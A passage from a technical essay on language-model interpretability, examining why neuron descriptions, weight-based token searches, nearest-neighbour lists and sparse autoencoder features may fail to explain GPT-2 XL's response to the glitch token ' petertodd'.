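Here $s$ is the prompt about 2000, $b$ is the prompt about 2023, and $z$ is the activation of neuron $a$ on $s$. $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the model's run on $b$ with neuron $a$ set to $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the answer.

Huang and colleagues applied this to six broad concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 descriptions, or 27% of the total. They devised two tasks for each concept, such as naming a country's capital, and made 256 pairs of prompts per task. They then swapped the activations of whole groups of neurons, from 1% to 100% of those under study. They selected some groups at random and others by description, starting with the highest-scoring descriptions that named the concept. They selected a third set by activations alone, choosing neurons that activated strongly on words for the concept and weakly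 on other words.

On most tasks, the groups of neurons selected by description had about as much effect as random groups. Numbers were the only exception, and even there selecting by description worked far worse than selecting by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best-matching activations accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, but that 20% is still 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron produced the expected change.

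If this also holds for concepts like evil, someone could collect every neuron in GPT-2 XL with a description like "villains in fiction", swap their activations, and do no better than if they had picked neurons at random. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a neuron might carry a concept that matters only in tasks nobody tried. Huang and colleagues concede this but argue that every failed task should lower our confidence in the descriptions.

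### The same neuron on different text

A neuron can also seem to mean different things in different collections of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly in one collection often suggested a single, simple concept, but those from another collection suggested a different one. The researchers attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embeddings and partly to common text collections covering only a narrow range of possible English.

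OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons are based on one sample of text excerpts. A sample of Bitcoin mailing lists or Reddit counting threads could lead to quite different descriptions of the same neurons, and each might be accurate for its own sample.

For neuron 2991 in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia has a note by GPT-4 Turbo that there is not enough information because "all the activation values are zero". This shows only that none of the excerpts GPT-4 Turbo received activated the neuron. The neuron may be dead, meaning it never activates, or something may have gone wrong with the data. But a neuron that responded only to a few glitch tokens would get the same note if the excerpts didn't contain those tokens.

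Neuron 0 has two descriptions on Neuronpedia. GPT-4 Turbo described it as responding to "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5 described it as responding to mentions of a particular basketball player, including his statistics, and to sequences of repeated numerals. The descriptions overlap slightly, since both can include a person's name, but a reader couldn't infer one from the other. Neither has a score, so it is unclear whether one is wrong or each covers part of what the neuron does.

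### Descriptions made from prompts that contain the token

A researcher could fix a sample that lacks " petertodd" by writing a few hundred prompts that contain the token, running GPT-2 XL on them, and including the results among each neuron's excerpts. GPT-4 or a newer model could then rewrite the description of any neuron that responded unusually. This would extend the counterexample step that Bills and colleagues used. GPT-4 would be very unlikely to generate " petertodd" as a counterexample to "days of the week", but a person could supply it.

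One could even do this for the whole vocabulary. With 100 excerpts of 64 tokens for each of the 50,257 tokens, the sample would have about 322 million tokens, 84 times as many as OpenAI's. GPT-2 XL is small enough to make that manageable, and no token would be missing. The sample would still miss many unusual combinations of tokens, because there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs alone. Fell suggests that there may be "glitch phrases", sequences of ordinary tokens that are so improbable to the model that they cause strange behaviour.

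The new descriptions would also need to be scored differently, because " petertodd" would again have almost no weight in a test on ordinary text. A separate score for prompts that contain the token would solve this.

A harder problem is that the explainer might name the wrong property. If a neuron responds strongly to " petertodd", GPT-4 will probably recognise the name and write something like "mentions of a Bitcoin developer". But the neuron may respond to every token that rarely appeared in the training data. Distinguishing these possibilities would require excerpts that also include other glitch tokens, such as " gmaxwell" and " attRot", and ordinary text about Bitcoin.

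Even then, the explainer might describe the neuron wrongly. If the neuron responds to all the glitch tokens, the right description is "tokens that were rare in training". But the excerpts don't show how often GPT-2 XL encountered a token, so the explainer might well write "usernames and fragments of code" instead. A puzzle about rare tokens could be added to the neuron puzzles that Bills and colleagues created, to test whether an explainer can recognise such a pattern. These puzzles are artificial patterns of activation with known correct descriptions, and Lee and colleagues used 19 of them to compare explainer prompts.

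### Small effects from many neurons

With the right prompts and controls, every neuron in GPT-2 XL could have an accurate description that takes " petertodd" into account. These descriptions would explain the model's behaviour only if a fairly small number of neurons produced most of it.

Neurons affect the output jointly. If we ignore the final normalisation and any effects on later layers, a neuron with activation $a_j$ adds $a_j\,(u_v \cdot w_{\text{out}}^j)$ to the score of token $v$, where $u_v$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and $w_{\text{out}}^j$ is the neuron's output weights. All the neurons together add

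$$\Delta_v = \sum_j a_j\,(u_v \cdot w_{\text{out}}^j)$$

Suppose " petertodd" causes 2,000 neurons to add 0.002 each to the score of " evil". Each neuron alone raises the odds of " evil" by only 0.2%, but together they add 4 to the score, which multiplies the odds by $e^4$, or about 55.

These 2,000 neurons would be less than 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. They might have descriptions such as "closing brackets" or "football scores", and every description could be accurate. None would mention evil, because evil isn't the main thing any of these neurons responds to or promotes. Longer descriptions could also list each neuron's small effects, but a reader would then have to add up thousands of them, and it would be easier to calculate the sum directly from the weights and activations.

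In the *New OpenAI Paper* thread, a reader asked why a concept should belong to a single neuron when it might just as well correspond to some random direction across many neurons. Another reader replied that the activation function treats each neuron separately. ReLU, a simpler relative of GPT-2's GeLU, replaces a neuron's negative values with zero. If two unrelated concepts share a neuron and one pushes it below zero, information about the other can be lost.

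This favors representing some concepts separately during training. But superposition does the least harm when concepts are rare, and " petertodd" is probably very rare in GPT-2 XL's training text, so the token is unlikely to have its own neuron.

The interventions by Huang and colleagues also suggest that many neurons contribute to a concept, since even common concepts such as verbs depended on large groups of neurons. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise a concept from neurons' activations. With one neuron, the F1 score was 0.60 if they selected the neuron by its description and 0.29 if they selected it at random. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. If half of the test examples fit the concept, a probe that labelled every example a match would score 0.67, so the 0.69 for random neurons may not show that they carry information about the concept.

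The response to " petertodd" could be more concentrated than this. Gurnee and colleagues' comma neuron shows that some neurons have one clear function. An unusual embedding might also activate a few first-layer neurons very strongly, before later layers have added to the residual stream. Nobody has published a measurement of how concentrated the response is in GPT-2 XL.

Part of the response may bypass neurons, and even accurate neuron descriptions wouldn't cover that part. The token's embedding stays in the residual stream, so attention layers can carry information from it directly to later positions. The erratic attention patterns reported in *GlitchProber* suggest that this route also matters, at least in Llama 2.

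Better explainers wouldn't change this. One reader in the *New OpenAI Paper* thread predicted that GPT-6 would be able to describe all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. Another doubted that any explainer could do this, because of superposition. Even if the first prediction is right, an accurate sentence about each neuron could still leave out an effect that only appears when thousands of neurons act together. Huang and colleagues similarly concluded from their interventions that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding what causes a model's behaviour.

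## How can one search from a neuron to tokens, and from a token to neurons?

OpenAI's neuron descriptions depend on a sample of text that probably doesn't contain " petertodd". A search over the vocabulary avoids this problem because all 50,257 tokens have embeddings, however rare they are. The results form a table with a row for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons and a column for each token. A row can be used to find the tokens most closely tied to one neuron, and the " petertodd" column to find the neurons most closely tied to that token. Most of the search methods differ only in which number goes in each cell.

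### Running every token through the model

The most direct number is the activation itself. Let $a_j(c, v)$ be the activation of neuron $j$ at the position of token $v$ in a short prompt $c$. Averaging over a set $C$ of such prompts gives

$$S_j(v) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} a_j(c, v)$$

Ten prompts would take about 500,000 short runs, which is little work for a model of this size. The full table has 15.4 billion cells, or about 31 gigabytes at two bytes each. The token is best entered by its number, so that the tokenizer can't split it, and with some ordinary text before it, because the first position in a text is unusual in GPT-2. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick traced one sentence through GPT-2 small and found that attention heads mostly attended to the first position.

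The ranking also needs a baseline. If we list the ten tokens that activate each neuron most, the lists together have 3,072,000 places, so the average token appears in about 61 lists. Finding " petertodd" in a few dozen lists would therefore not be unusual.

This method covers every token but very few contexts. For example, a neuron might respond to " petertodd" only in a discussion of Bitcoin. $S_j(v)$ also omits a token's effect, through the attention layers, on neurons at later positions.

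Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, estimated these effects on later positions for the first layer of GPT-2 small. Six of that layer's attention heads take a broad average of the preceding text. Gibson approximated their joint output as a sum of contributions, one from each preceding token, then ranked the whole vocabulary by how much each token would raise or lower a neuron's input. This requires only the model's weights and one sample text for calibration. For neuron 704, the highest contributions came from tokens such as "favour", "Scotland" and "NHS", and the lowest from "favor", "Texas" and "gotten". The neuron apparently distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, although it didn't activate on the sample text. On 1,000 other texts, the estimated and true contributions had a median correlation of 0.95.

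Most of the neurons that Gibson selected had a recognisable topic, but for some the top tokens were only glitch tokens. Gibson used a language model to label the neurons and told it to leave out these "glitch neurons". Leaving them out makes sense in a study of topics, but they would be the first neurons to look at in a study of " petertodd".

### Input weights

A cheaper method uses only the model's weights, as some of the token lists in OpenAI's dataset do. On the input side, each token's score is

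$$I_j(v) = w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot \hat{e}_v$$

where $\hat{e}_v$ is the token's normalised embedding. This should work best in the first layer, where only one attention layer comes before the neurons.

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024), Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues tested how well token embeddings account for neurons' input weights in GPT-2 small. For each neuron, they took the token embeddings most similar to its input weights and added them one at a time, keeping each only if it brought the sum closer to the direction of the weights. They used unweighted sums because a weighted sum of enough embeddings can reproduce any vector. In the first layer, the cosine similarity between the sum and the weights was at least 0.5 for more than 80% of neurons, though this count includes some matches with attention heads. One sum with a cosine similarity of 0.69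 consisted largely of male first names, and Neuronpedia's description of that neuron is "first names of people".

The square of the cosine is the share of the weights' squared length that the sum accounts for, so a cosine of 0.5 leaves three quarters unexplained and 0.69 leaves about half. In the middle layers, only 30–50% of neurons reached even 0.3, although Knittel and colleagues also let the sum include the outputs of earlier neurons and attention heads. Input weights are thus a fair guide to GPT-2's first layer but a poor guide to later layers.

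### Output weights and the " an" neuron

The corresponding score for the output side multiplies the neuron's output weights by the token's row in the unembedding matrix:

$$O_j(v) = w_{\text{out}}^j \cdot u_v$$

This is the neuron's direct effect on the token's score per unit of activation. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in GPT-2's late layers that each raise or lower the scores of a set of related tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single digits. The neurons that lower scores are typically in later layers than those that raise them.

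The best-documented case is a neuron that a hackathon team found in GPT-2 Large in 2023. The team wanted to know how the model chooses between " a" and " an", given that the choice depends on a word it hasn't yet produced. They wrote a prompt about picking an apple, after which the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model switched to " a". They then copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run and measured how much of the difference came back:

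$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}$$

Here $D$ is the score of " an" minus the score of " a". Copying all of feed-forward layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference, and copying only neuron 892 of that layer recovered 50%. The layer's other 5,119 neurons therefore made no net contribution.

A result from one prompt could be a coincidence, so the team also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more strongly the neuron activated, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The weights also link the neuron to " an". The neuron's output score is higher for " an" than for any other token, though variants such as "An" also score high, and no other neuron has as high a score for " an".

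A high output score alone is less reliable. The team used output scores to identify neuron 1921 in layer 28 as a possible " though" neuron, but its activation didn't reliably match when the model predicted " though". The neuron also promotes " however", and the test counted every " however" as a miss. The team then searched for neuron-token pairs in which the neuron had a high score only for that token and the token had a high score only from that neuron. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation was strongly linked to the model's prediction of the token.

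Output scores also leave out how strongly a neuron activates. And a list of the neurons that promote " petertodd" would help explain when GPT-2 XL writes the token, while the puzzle is mostly about what models do after reading it. For that, we can combine two of the tables. If $v$ is " petertodd" and $t$ is a token such as " evil", then

$$S_j(v)\,O_j(t)$$

is neuron $j$'s typical direct contribution to the score of " evil" immediately after " petertodd". Sorting the neurons by this product would show whether a few of them account for most of the effect.

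Weights are harder to interpret in newer models because many use gated neurons, which have two input vectors and multiply the results. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a neuron in OLMo whose output weights match " again" and whose two input vectors both point away from it. From the weights, they expected both inputs to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive. When they ran the model, 67.7% of activations were negative, with a positive gate and a negative second input. The clear link to " again" appeared only when both inputs were negative, which happened 17% of the time. GPT-2 doesn't have this problem because each of its neurons has only one input vector.

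### Translating all the weights into tokens

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this approach to every weight matrix in a transformer. Let $E$ be the matrix that has the token embeddings as its columns. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by $E$ gives its output scores for the whole vocabulary, at least in a model like GPT-2 that uses one matrix for input and output. For the input weights $w$, they use a second matrix $E'$ for which $EE'$ is the identity matrix. If $x$ is the residual stream, then

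$$x \cdot w = (xE) \cdot (wE'^{\mathsf{T}})$$

Each bracket on the right is a list of 50,257 numbers, one per token, so one can view the neuron as comparing two weighted lists of tokens.

Dar and colleagues replace $E'$ with the transpose of $E$, which turns the second bracket into $wE$. They do this because people can only read the top of such a list, and with an exact inverse the top entries represent the whole vector badly. The replacement would be accurate if the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, but in GPT-J they don't. *Mapping the semantic void* reports that their centroid is 1.718 from the origin and that a typical embedding has a length of about 2. A shared direction therefore accounts for about 74% of a typical embedding's squared length, since $1.718^2 / 2^2 \approx 0.74$. In an even spread over 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would account for about 0.02% on average.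 The shared part adds the same amount to every token's score, so it doesn't change the order of the list, but the list no longer represents the weights accurately. The method also ignores biases and normalisation.

The main advantage for " petertodd" is that the method also covers attention, which a search through neurons alone would miss. If $W_{VO}$ is the matrix that an attention head applies to what it copies from an earlier position, then $E'W_{VO}E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token. The " petertodd" row gives the tokens that the head would promote when it attends to " petertodd".

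### Ready-made indexes

Garde, Kran and Barez (2023), in *DeepDecipher*, built a website where a user can enter a token and get a list of the neurons that respond to it. The search uses data from Neuron2Graph. This method takes the excerpts that most activate a neuron, replaces their tokens one by one to find which ones matter, and stores those tokens in a graph. For "apple", the search returned eight neurons. Five concerned the company, two concerned the fruit, and one was unclear.

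When Garde and colleagues published the tool, the search covered only one small model, not GPT-2 XL. It also returned no neurons for "hola" or "morose" because no neuron's graph contained those words, though they must activate some neurons. It would probably return none for " petertodd" for the same reason.

DeepDecipher also displays data from Neuroscope, which stores the 20 excerpts that activate each neuron most. For GPT-2 models, these come from about nine billion tokens of OpenWebText, over 2,000 times as much text as OpenAI used for its descriptions. A token that makes up one in a billion tokens should occur about nine times in that much text, and the chance that it is missing is about 1 in 8,000. Neuroscope covers all four sizes of GPT-2, with about 6.1 million excerpts for GPT-2 XL. Searching them for " petertodd" would be an easy first step. It would reveal any neuron that responds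 to the token more strongly than to almost anything else, provided that OpenWebText contains the token, but it would miss weaker responses.

### Searching by gradient

The remaining approach starts from a result and works backwards to an input. Rumbelow and Watkins were developing a method of this kind when they came across the glitch tokens. With image models, researchers can start from random pixels and adjust them little by little until the model is as confident as possible that it has been given a goldfish. Tokens can't change little by little, so Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted vectors in the embedding space instead, while keeping them close to the embeddings of real tokens. A simple version of this maximises

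$$\log P(t \mid x_1, \dots, x_k) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} \min_v \|x_i - e_v\|^2$$

where $t$ is the token that the model should produce, $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the input vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for straying from real tokens. To search for inputs that excite a neuron, one would replace the first term with the neuron's activation.

Inputs found in this way can be misleading. One reader applied the method to a paragraph about Covid and allowed it to change only some of the tokens. A few odd substitutions forced a chosen output fairly reliably. Such a prompt can push the model into an output, but it doesn't show that anything similar happens in normal text.

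The reader who searched for GPT-2 prompts that lead to " petertodd" used HotFlip, a technique that swaps whole tokens. It takes the gradient $\nabla_i$ of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, and estimates how the loss would change with token $v$ in that position:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_i$$

Multiplying once by the embedding matrix gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The program makes the most promising swap, then moves to another position and repeats.

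The reader had banned " petertodd" itself from the prompts, and the tokens "ertodd", " Todd" and "todd" often appeared instead. They also appeared often without the ban, apparently because they led to " petertodd" more reliably than the token itself did. The reader suspected a quirk in how the code measures loss. If that wasn't the cause, the result suggests that GPT-2 had linked token 37444 to the name Todd without ever receiving the token's letters. In another run, a nonsense prompt led GPT-2 to write " SolidGoldMagikarp" twice in a row. This is consistent with Land and Bartolo's results, which didn't confirm the token as under-trained in GPT-2.

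### Why glitch tokens crowd into lists of neighbours

Many searches end by looking up the tokens nearest to some vector, which can give badly misleading results. Rumbelow and Watkins listed the tokens with the embeddings closest to " newcom", a fragment that kept appearing in GPT-3's answers, and found many glitch tokens among them. They then got similar lists for almost all the other tokens they tried, so the first list was less significant than it had seemed.

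Training left GPT-J's glitch tokens unusually close to the centroid, and simple geometry does the rest. Measure everything from the centroid, and take a query vector of length 1. This is a typical length, since 95% of GPT-J's tokens are between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, according to *Mapping the semantic void II*. A glitch token of length 0.063 at right angles to the query has a squared distance from it of

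$$1^2 + 0.063^2 \approx 1.004$$

An ordinary token has a length of about 1.003. If $\cos\theta$ is its cosine similarity to the query, its squared distance is

$$1^2 + 1.003^2 - 2(1.003)\cos\theta \approx 2.006\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

This is less than 1.004 only if $\cos\theta$ exceeds about 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 practically never occurs by chance. Related words can reach 0.5, but for most queries few do, so the glitch tokens fill the remaining places.

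A dot product gives a different ranking:

| Token | Cosine with query | Squared distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, closely related | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Glitch token | 0 | 1.004 | 0 |
| Ordinary, loosely related | 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary, unrelated | 0 | 2.01 | 0 |

The glitch token ranks second by distance, but by dot product it ranks below the loosely related token and ties with the unrelated one. Its dot product with the query cannot exceed 0.063, even if the two point in the same direction.

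The same geometry explains why Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens at the centres of their clusters. Take a cluster of 50 tokens of length 1 in which every pair has a cosine of 0.1. The squared length of their average is

$$\frac{1 + 49 \times 0.1}{50} \approx 0.12$$

The cluster's centre is therefore about 0.34 from the centroid and about 0.94 from each of the cluster's members, so a glitch token next to the centroid is much closer to the cluster's centre than any member is.

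A reader of *Mapping the semantic void* objected that it only makes sense to compare embeddings after LayerNorm, the normalisation step that comes before each layer. LayerNorm gives all vectors about the same length, so distances between them rank tokens in the same order as cosines measured from the origin. But comparing embeddings this way barely helps in GPT-J. An ordinary embedding is the sum of the centroid, which has length 1.718, and a part specific to that token, which has length about 1 and is roughly perpendicular to the centroid. Its cosine with a glitch token, which is almost pure centroid, is about 0.86, while its cosine with an unrelated ordinary token is about 0.75. A related token ranks above the glitch token only if the two ordinary tokens' specific parts have a cosine above about 0.46, which is nearly the same threshold as before.

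A commenter identified the pattern as hubness, a known effect in which a few items are the nearest neighbours of very many others. It tends to strengthen as the number of dimensions grows, and items near the centre are the most likely to become hubs. Hubness is apparently also why a music retrieval system kept returning Joni Mitchell's "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter", which researchers had struggled to explain.

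### The opposite problem in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, the anomalous tokens' embeddings are unusually far from the centroid, so being close to it can't make them hubs. But their embeddings are also longer, which gives them an advantage in dot products, and the output scores of GPT-2 XL's neurons are dot products.

We can roughly estimate how large the effect could be by assuming that the neurons' output weights point in random directions and that the anomalous tokens' vectors all point the same way. To be among a neuron's ten highest-scoring tokens, an ordinary token must score about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. An anomalous token's vector is 1.8 times as long, so it needs only about 2 of its own standard deviations. That would happen for about 2.5% of neurons, or nearly 8,000 of them, and the whole group of anomalous tokens would appear on the list together. These neurons do raise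 the anomalous tokens' scores, but those scores start so low that the model would almost never write the tokens anyway, so the list is weak evidence of what the neuron is for.

McCormick found similar clutter in GPT-2 small and filtered it out. GPT-2 has a built-in bias for or against predicting each token, whatever the text. The bias is most positive for common words such as "the" and most negative for many word fragments and rare tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". When the tokens closest to a vector had too extreme a total bias, McCormick replaced the whole list with "(high bias)". McCormick thinks this probably also hides some meaningful results, and it would certainly be the wrong filter for studying glitch tokens.

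A correction would lose less information than a filter. One could compare each output score with the same token's scores from all the other neurons:

$$z_j(v) = \frac{O_j(v) - \mu_v}{s_v}$$

where $\mu_v$ and $s_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's column in the table. A long embedding raises both the score and the standard deviation, so it no longer gives the token an advantage.

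### When is a glitch token in a list a finding?

If " petertodd" appears among a neuron's top ten tokens, the first thing to check is how many other neurons' lists include it. If it is in thousands of lists rather than around 61, it is a hub, and its place in any one list means very little.

The other tokens in the list also help show what the neuron responds to. If " petertodd" appears alongside " attRot" and "rawdownload", the neuron probably responds to a direction that under-trained tokens share. That might help explain why the model fails to repeat such tokens, but it would not explain an association between " petertodd" and villains, because " attRot" would then have the same association.

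Weak matches also need to be compared with chance. Knittel and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 small that responds to tokens such as "CNN" and "TRUMP". Its output weights had a cosine of 0.07 with the token "Greenwald", and they suggested that the model may have overfitted to news about the journalist Glenn Greenwald. But in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, about 1,300 of 50,257 random vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, would match at least that well. In GPT-2 XL, the best of 50,257 random matches would have a cosine of about 0.1, so a " petertodd" match should be well above that before anyone interprets it.

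The results also depend on the model. In GPT-J, " petertodd" is the 74th closest token to the centroid, so it should appear in all sorts of lists. Its own nearest neighbours are probably other tokens near the centroid, which may be why Watkins found nothing sinister among them. In GPT-2 XL, its distance from the centroid is about average, so that distance gives no particular reason for it to appear. If it ranked high for a few GPT-2 XL neurons and other glitch tokens did not, it would be worth using the hackathon team's method for " an" to copy those neurons' activations from a prompt with " petertodd" into the same prompt with " gmaxwell" and see whether the model's answer changes.

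## Do descriptions of features or whole activations do better than descriptions of neurons?

If thousands of neurons share the response to " petertodd", descriptions of single neurons will miss it. Newer methods describe something larger. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a sum of directions, called features, and a person or a language model then labels each feature in words. Other methods use a language model to turn a whole activation into text. (From here on, "activation" often means the entire vector at one position in the text, usually the residual stream, rather than one neuron's output.)

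### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The autoencoder takes the residual stream $x$ halfway through the model. Its encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

This is almost the same formula as for a neuron. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation:

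$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\Big]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could lower this second penalty without pushing more features to zero, by making every activation smaller and every direction longer.

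The three autoencoders had between 1 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Features are usually easier to describe than neurons because the autoencoder can have far more of them. If cricket and tax law have different directions in the residual stream, a single feature for both would reconstruct at least one of them badly. With two features, the autoencoder can reconstruct either topic by activating just one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that 100 random features were significantly more interpretable on average than 100 random neurons.

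However, the training objective doesn't reward readable features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the loss would be just as low if nobody could understand them. The labels come afterwards, usually from excerpts that strongly activate the feature, so they can miss a rare token for the same reason that neuron descriptions do.

### Neurons against directions in GPT-2 small

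One informal test on Neuronpedia compared GPT-2 small's neurons with about 325,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder that OpenAI released. The tester entered a passage about the *Odyssey* and looked at the 25 neurons and 25 directions with the highest activations. A neuron or direction counted as a match if it activated most strongly on the same token in the passage as in its stored excerpts. Only 4 of the 25 neurons matched, and most of those also activated on unrelated tokens. All 25 directions matched, counting one whose tokens differed slightly ("insight" and "insights").

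The directions' advantage depended on the layer. Of the 25 directions, 22 came from the first layer, where a direction can match by responding to one word wherever it appears. When that layer was excluded, 22 of the top 25 still matched, but the last layer's directions did badly, and in some middle layers the neurons did nearly as well as the directions. The test also used only one passage and one judge.

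A search for the colour red shows the difference between a token and a concept. The top direction responded to the token "red" even inside "Credentials", and the colour accounted for only about 35% of its activations. A better direction in the next layer also responded to "crimson", though more weakly. The tester found neurons for colours in general but none for red.

Directions can also have misleading labels. One direction responded most strongly to "love" in each of its 20 stored excerpts, and GPT-4 described it accordingly. The direction stopped responding when the tester replaced "love" with "like", but it did respond to "hate".

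Recent work has narrowed the gap between neurons and features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons' strongest activations were about as interpretable as those of transcoder features, but neurons' weaker activations were less interpretable. In late layers, more than half of all feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) similarly reports that researchers can trace a model's behaviour through neurons as effectively as through sparse autoencoder features, and with equally few units. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site's developers returned to neurons in November 2026, covering 8.6 million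 from nine models.

But features did much better on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The chosen feature activated on the phrase in its strongest excerpt 75.6% of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never did. A single username is narrower still, so a feature seems more promising than a neuron for " petertodd", if the autoencoder has one for it.

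### Labels for garbled text

Several features of GPT-2 small have labels that sound relevant to glitch tokens. One in an early layer is labeled "unintelligible characters" on Neuronpedia and is active on about one token in 50,000. The label describes the input that activates the feature, but not how the feature affects the model's output. The tokens that the feature promotes are more informative. Nine of the top ten are single bytes from characters outside plain English, and the tenth is a whole Chinese character. Perhaps the feature helps the model continue a character that the tokenizer has split into pieces.

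Another feature has two labels that hardly overlap. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "words with special characters, possibly indicating encoding errors or language variations". GPT-4o mini described it as emphasis that reflects digital media and young people. Neuronpedia gives no score for either label. The feature comes from the start of the residual stream, before any layer has added to it. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, the tokens that the feature promotes most should be roughly the ones that activate it most. The tokens it promotes most are soft hyphens (invisible marks that allow a line break inside a word) and other special hyphens, so "soft hyphens" is probably a better label than either of these.

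A third feature, in the middle of the model, could mislead someone investigating " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that contains the name of a Pokémon. GPT-4o mini described the feature as "related to coding and gaming, particularly in relation to Pokémon". But the feature is active on 0.766% of tokens, which is far too often for a feature about Pokémon. The tokens it promotes, such as " respectively" and " itself", have no obvious link to games either.

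According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), descriptions improve when they cover both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. That would help with " petertodd", because a label such as "unusual usernames" could accurately describe what activates a feature without explaining why the model writes about villains.

### What an autoencoder does with a rare token

Training puts little pressure on an autoencoder to learn a separate feature for a rare token, because that feature would seldom reduce the error. If a token makes up a share $p$ of the training text and its own feature would reduce the squared error by $\Delta$ at each occurrence, the average reduction is $p\Delta$. For a token that occurs once in a billion tokens, this is $10^{-9}\Delta$. A feature that reduces the error by only $\Delta/1000$, but on a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, gives an average reduction of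 $10^{-7}\Delta$, which is a hundred times larger.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a popular set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, which includes the "unintelligible characters" feature. In all three layers they plotted, the autoencoders reconstructed rarer tokens less accurately. The most common tokens had their own features, while less common ones shared features with tokens of similar meaning.

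If the same holds for " petertodd", the autoencoder might represent it with features for usernames and cryptocurrency. Whatever is specific to the token would end up in the reconstruction error, which has no label. No published work appears to have measured this error for glitch tokens, though it would be easy to do in GPT-2 small by comparing the error for " petertodd" with the errors for " gmaxwell" and for ordinary tokens that are about as rare.

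A wider autoencoder might help, but some of the error would remain. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. The first part shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider, while the second stays mostly constant.

Even if a wide autoencoder had a " petertodd" feature, researchers might overlook it. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead. A feature that responded only to a one-in-a-billion token would be counted as dead in about 99% of such samples.

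Dooms and Wilhelm's own remedy is a lookup table with one vector per token, which the decoder adds to its output:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + t_v$$

Here $t_v$ is the vector for the current token $v$. It starts as a fraction of the activation that the token produces on its own, so even a token that never occurs in the autoencoder's training text gets a baseline. This should make the reconstruction of " petertodd" more accurate, but it wouldn't explain the token, because $t_v$ is another unlabelled vector.

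### Reading a whole activation

Other methods try to interpret the activation directly, without using features. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training, but its output is only a list of single tokens.

InversionView, a method from 2024, looks for other inputs that would have produced nearly the same activation. If $f(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces and $z$ is the activation of interest, it looks for members of the set

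$$\{x : d(f(x), z) \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\varepsilon$ sets how close the match must be. Researchers train a second model to propose such inputs. Whatever the inputs have in common is information that the activation contains, and whatever varies between them is information that it has lost. If " petertodd" could be replaced by almost any rare username without much change in the activation, the model would barely be distinguishing between them. An advantage of this method is that one can run each proposed input through the original model, so an invented answer is easy to catch. The second model could still fail to propose some inputs that belong in the set, especially ones with rare tokens.

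Patchscopes, also from 2024, inserts the activation into a different prompt and has the model continue the text. The prompt might describe a few well-known people and places and end with a placeholder. The researcher replaces the placeholder's vector with the activation.

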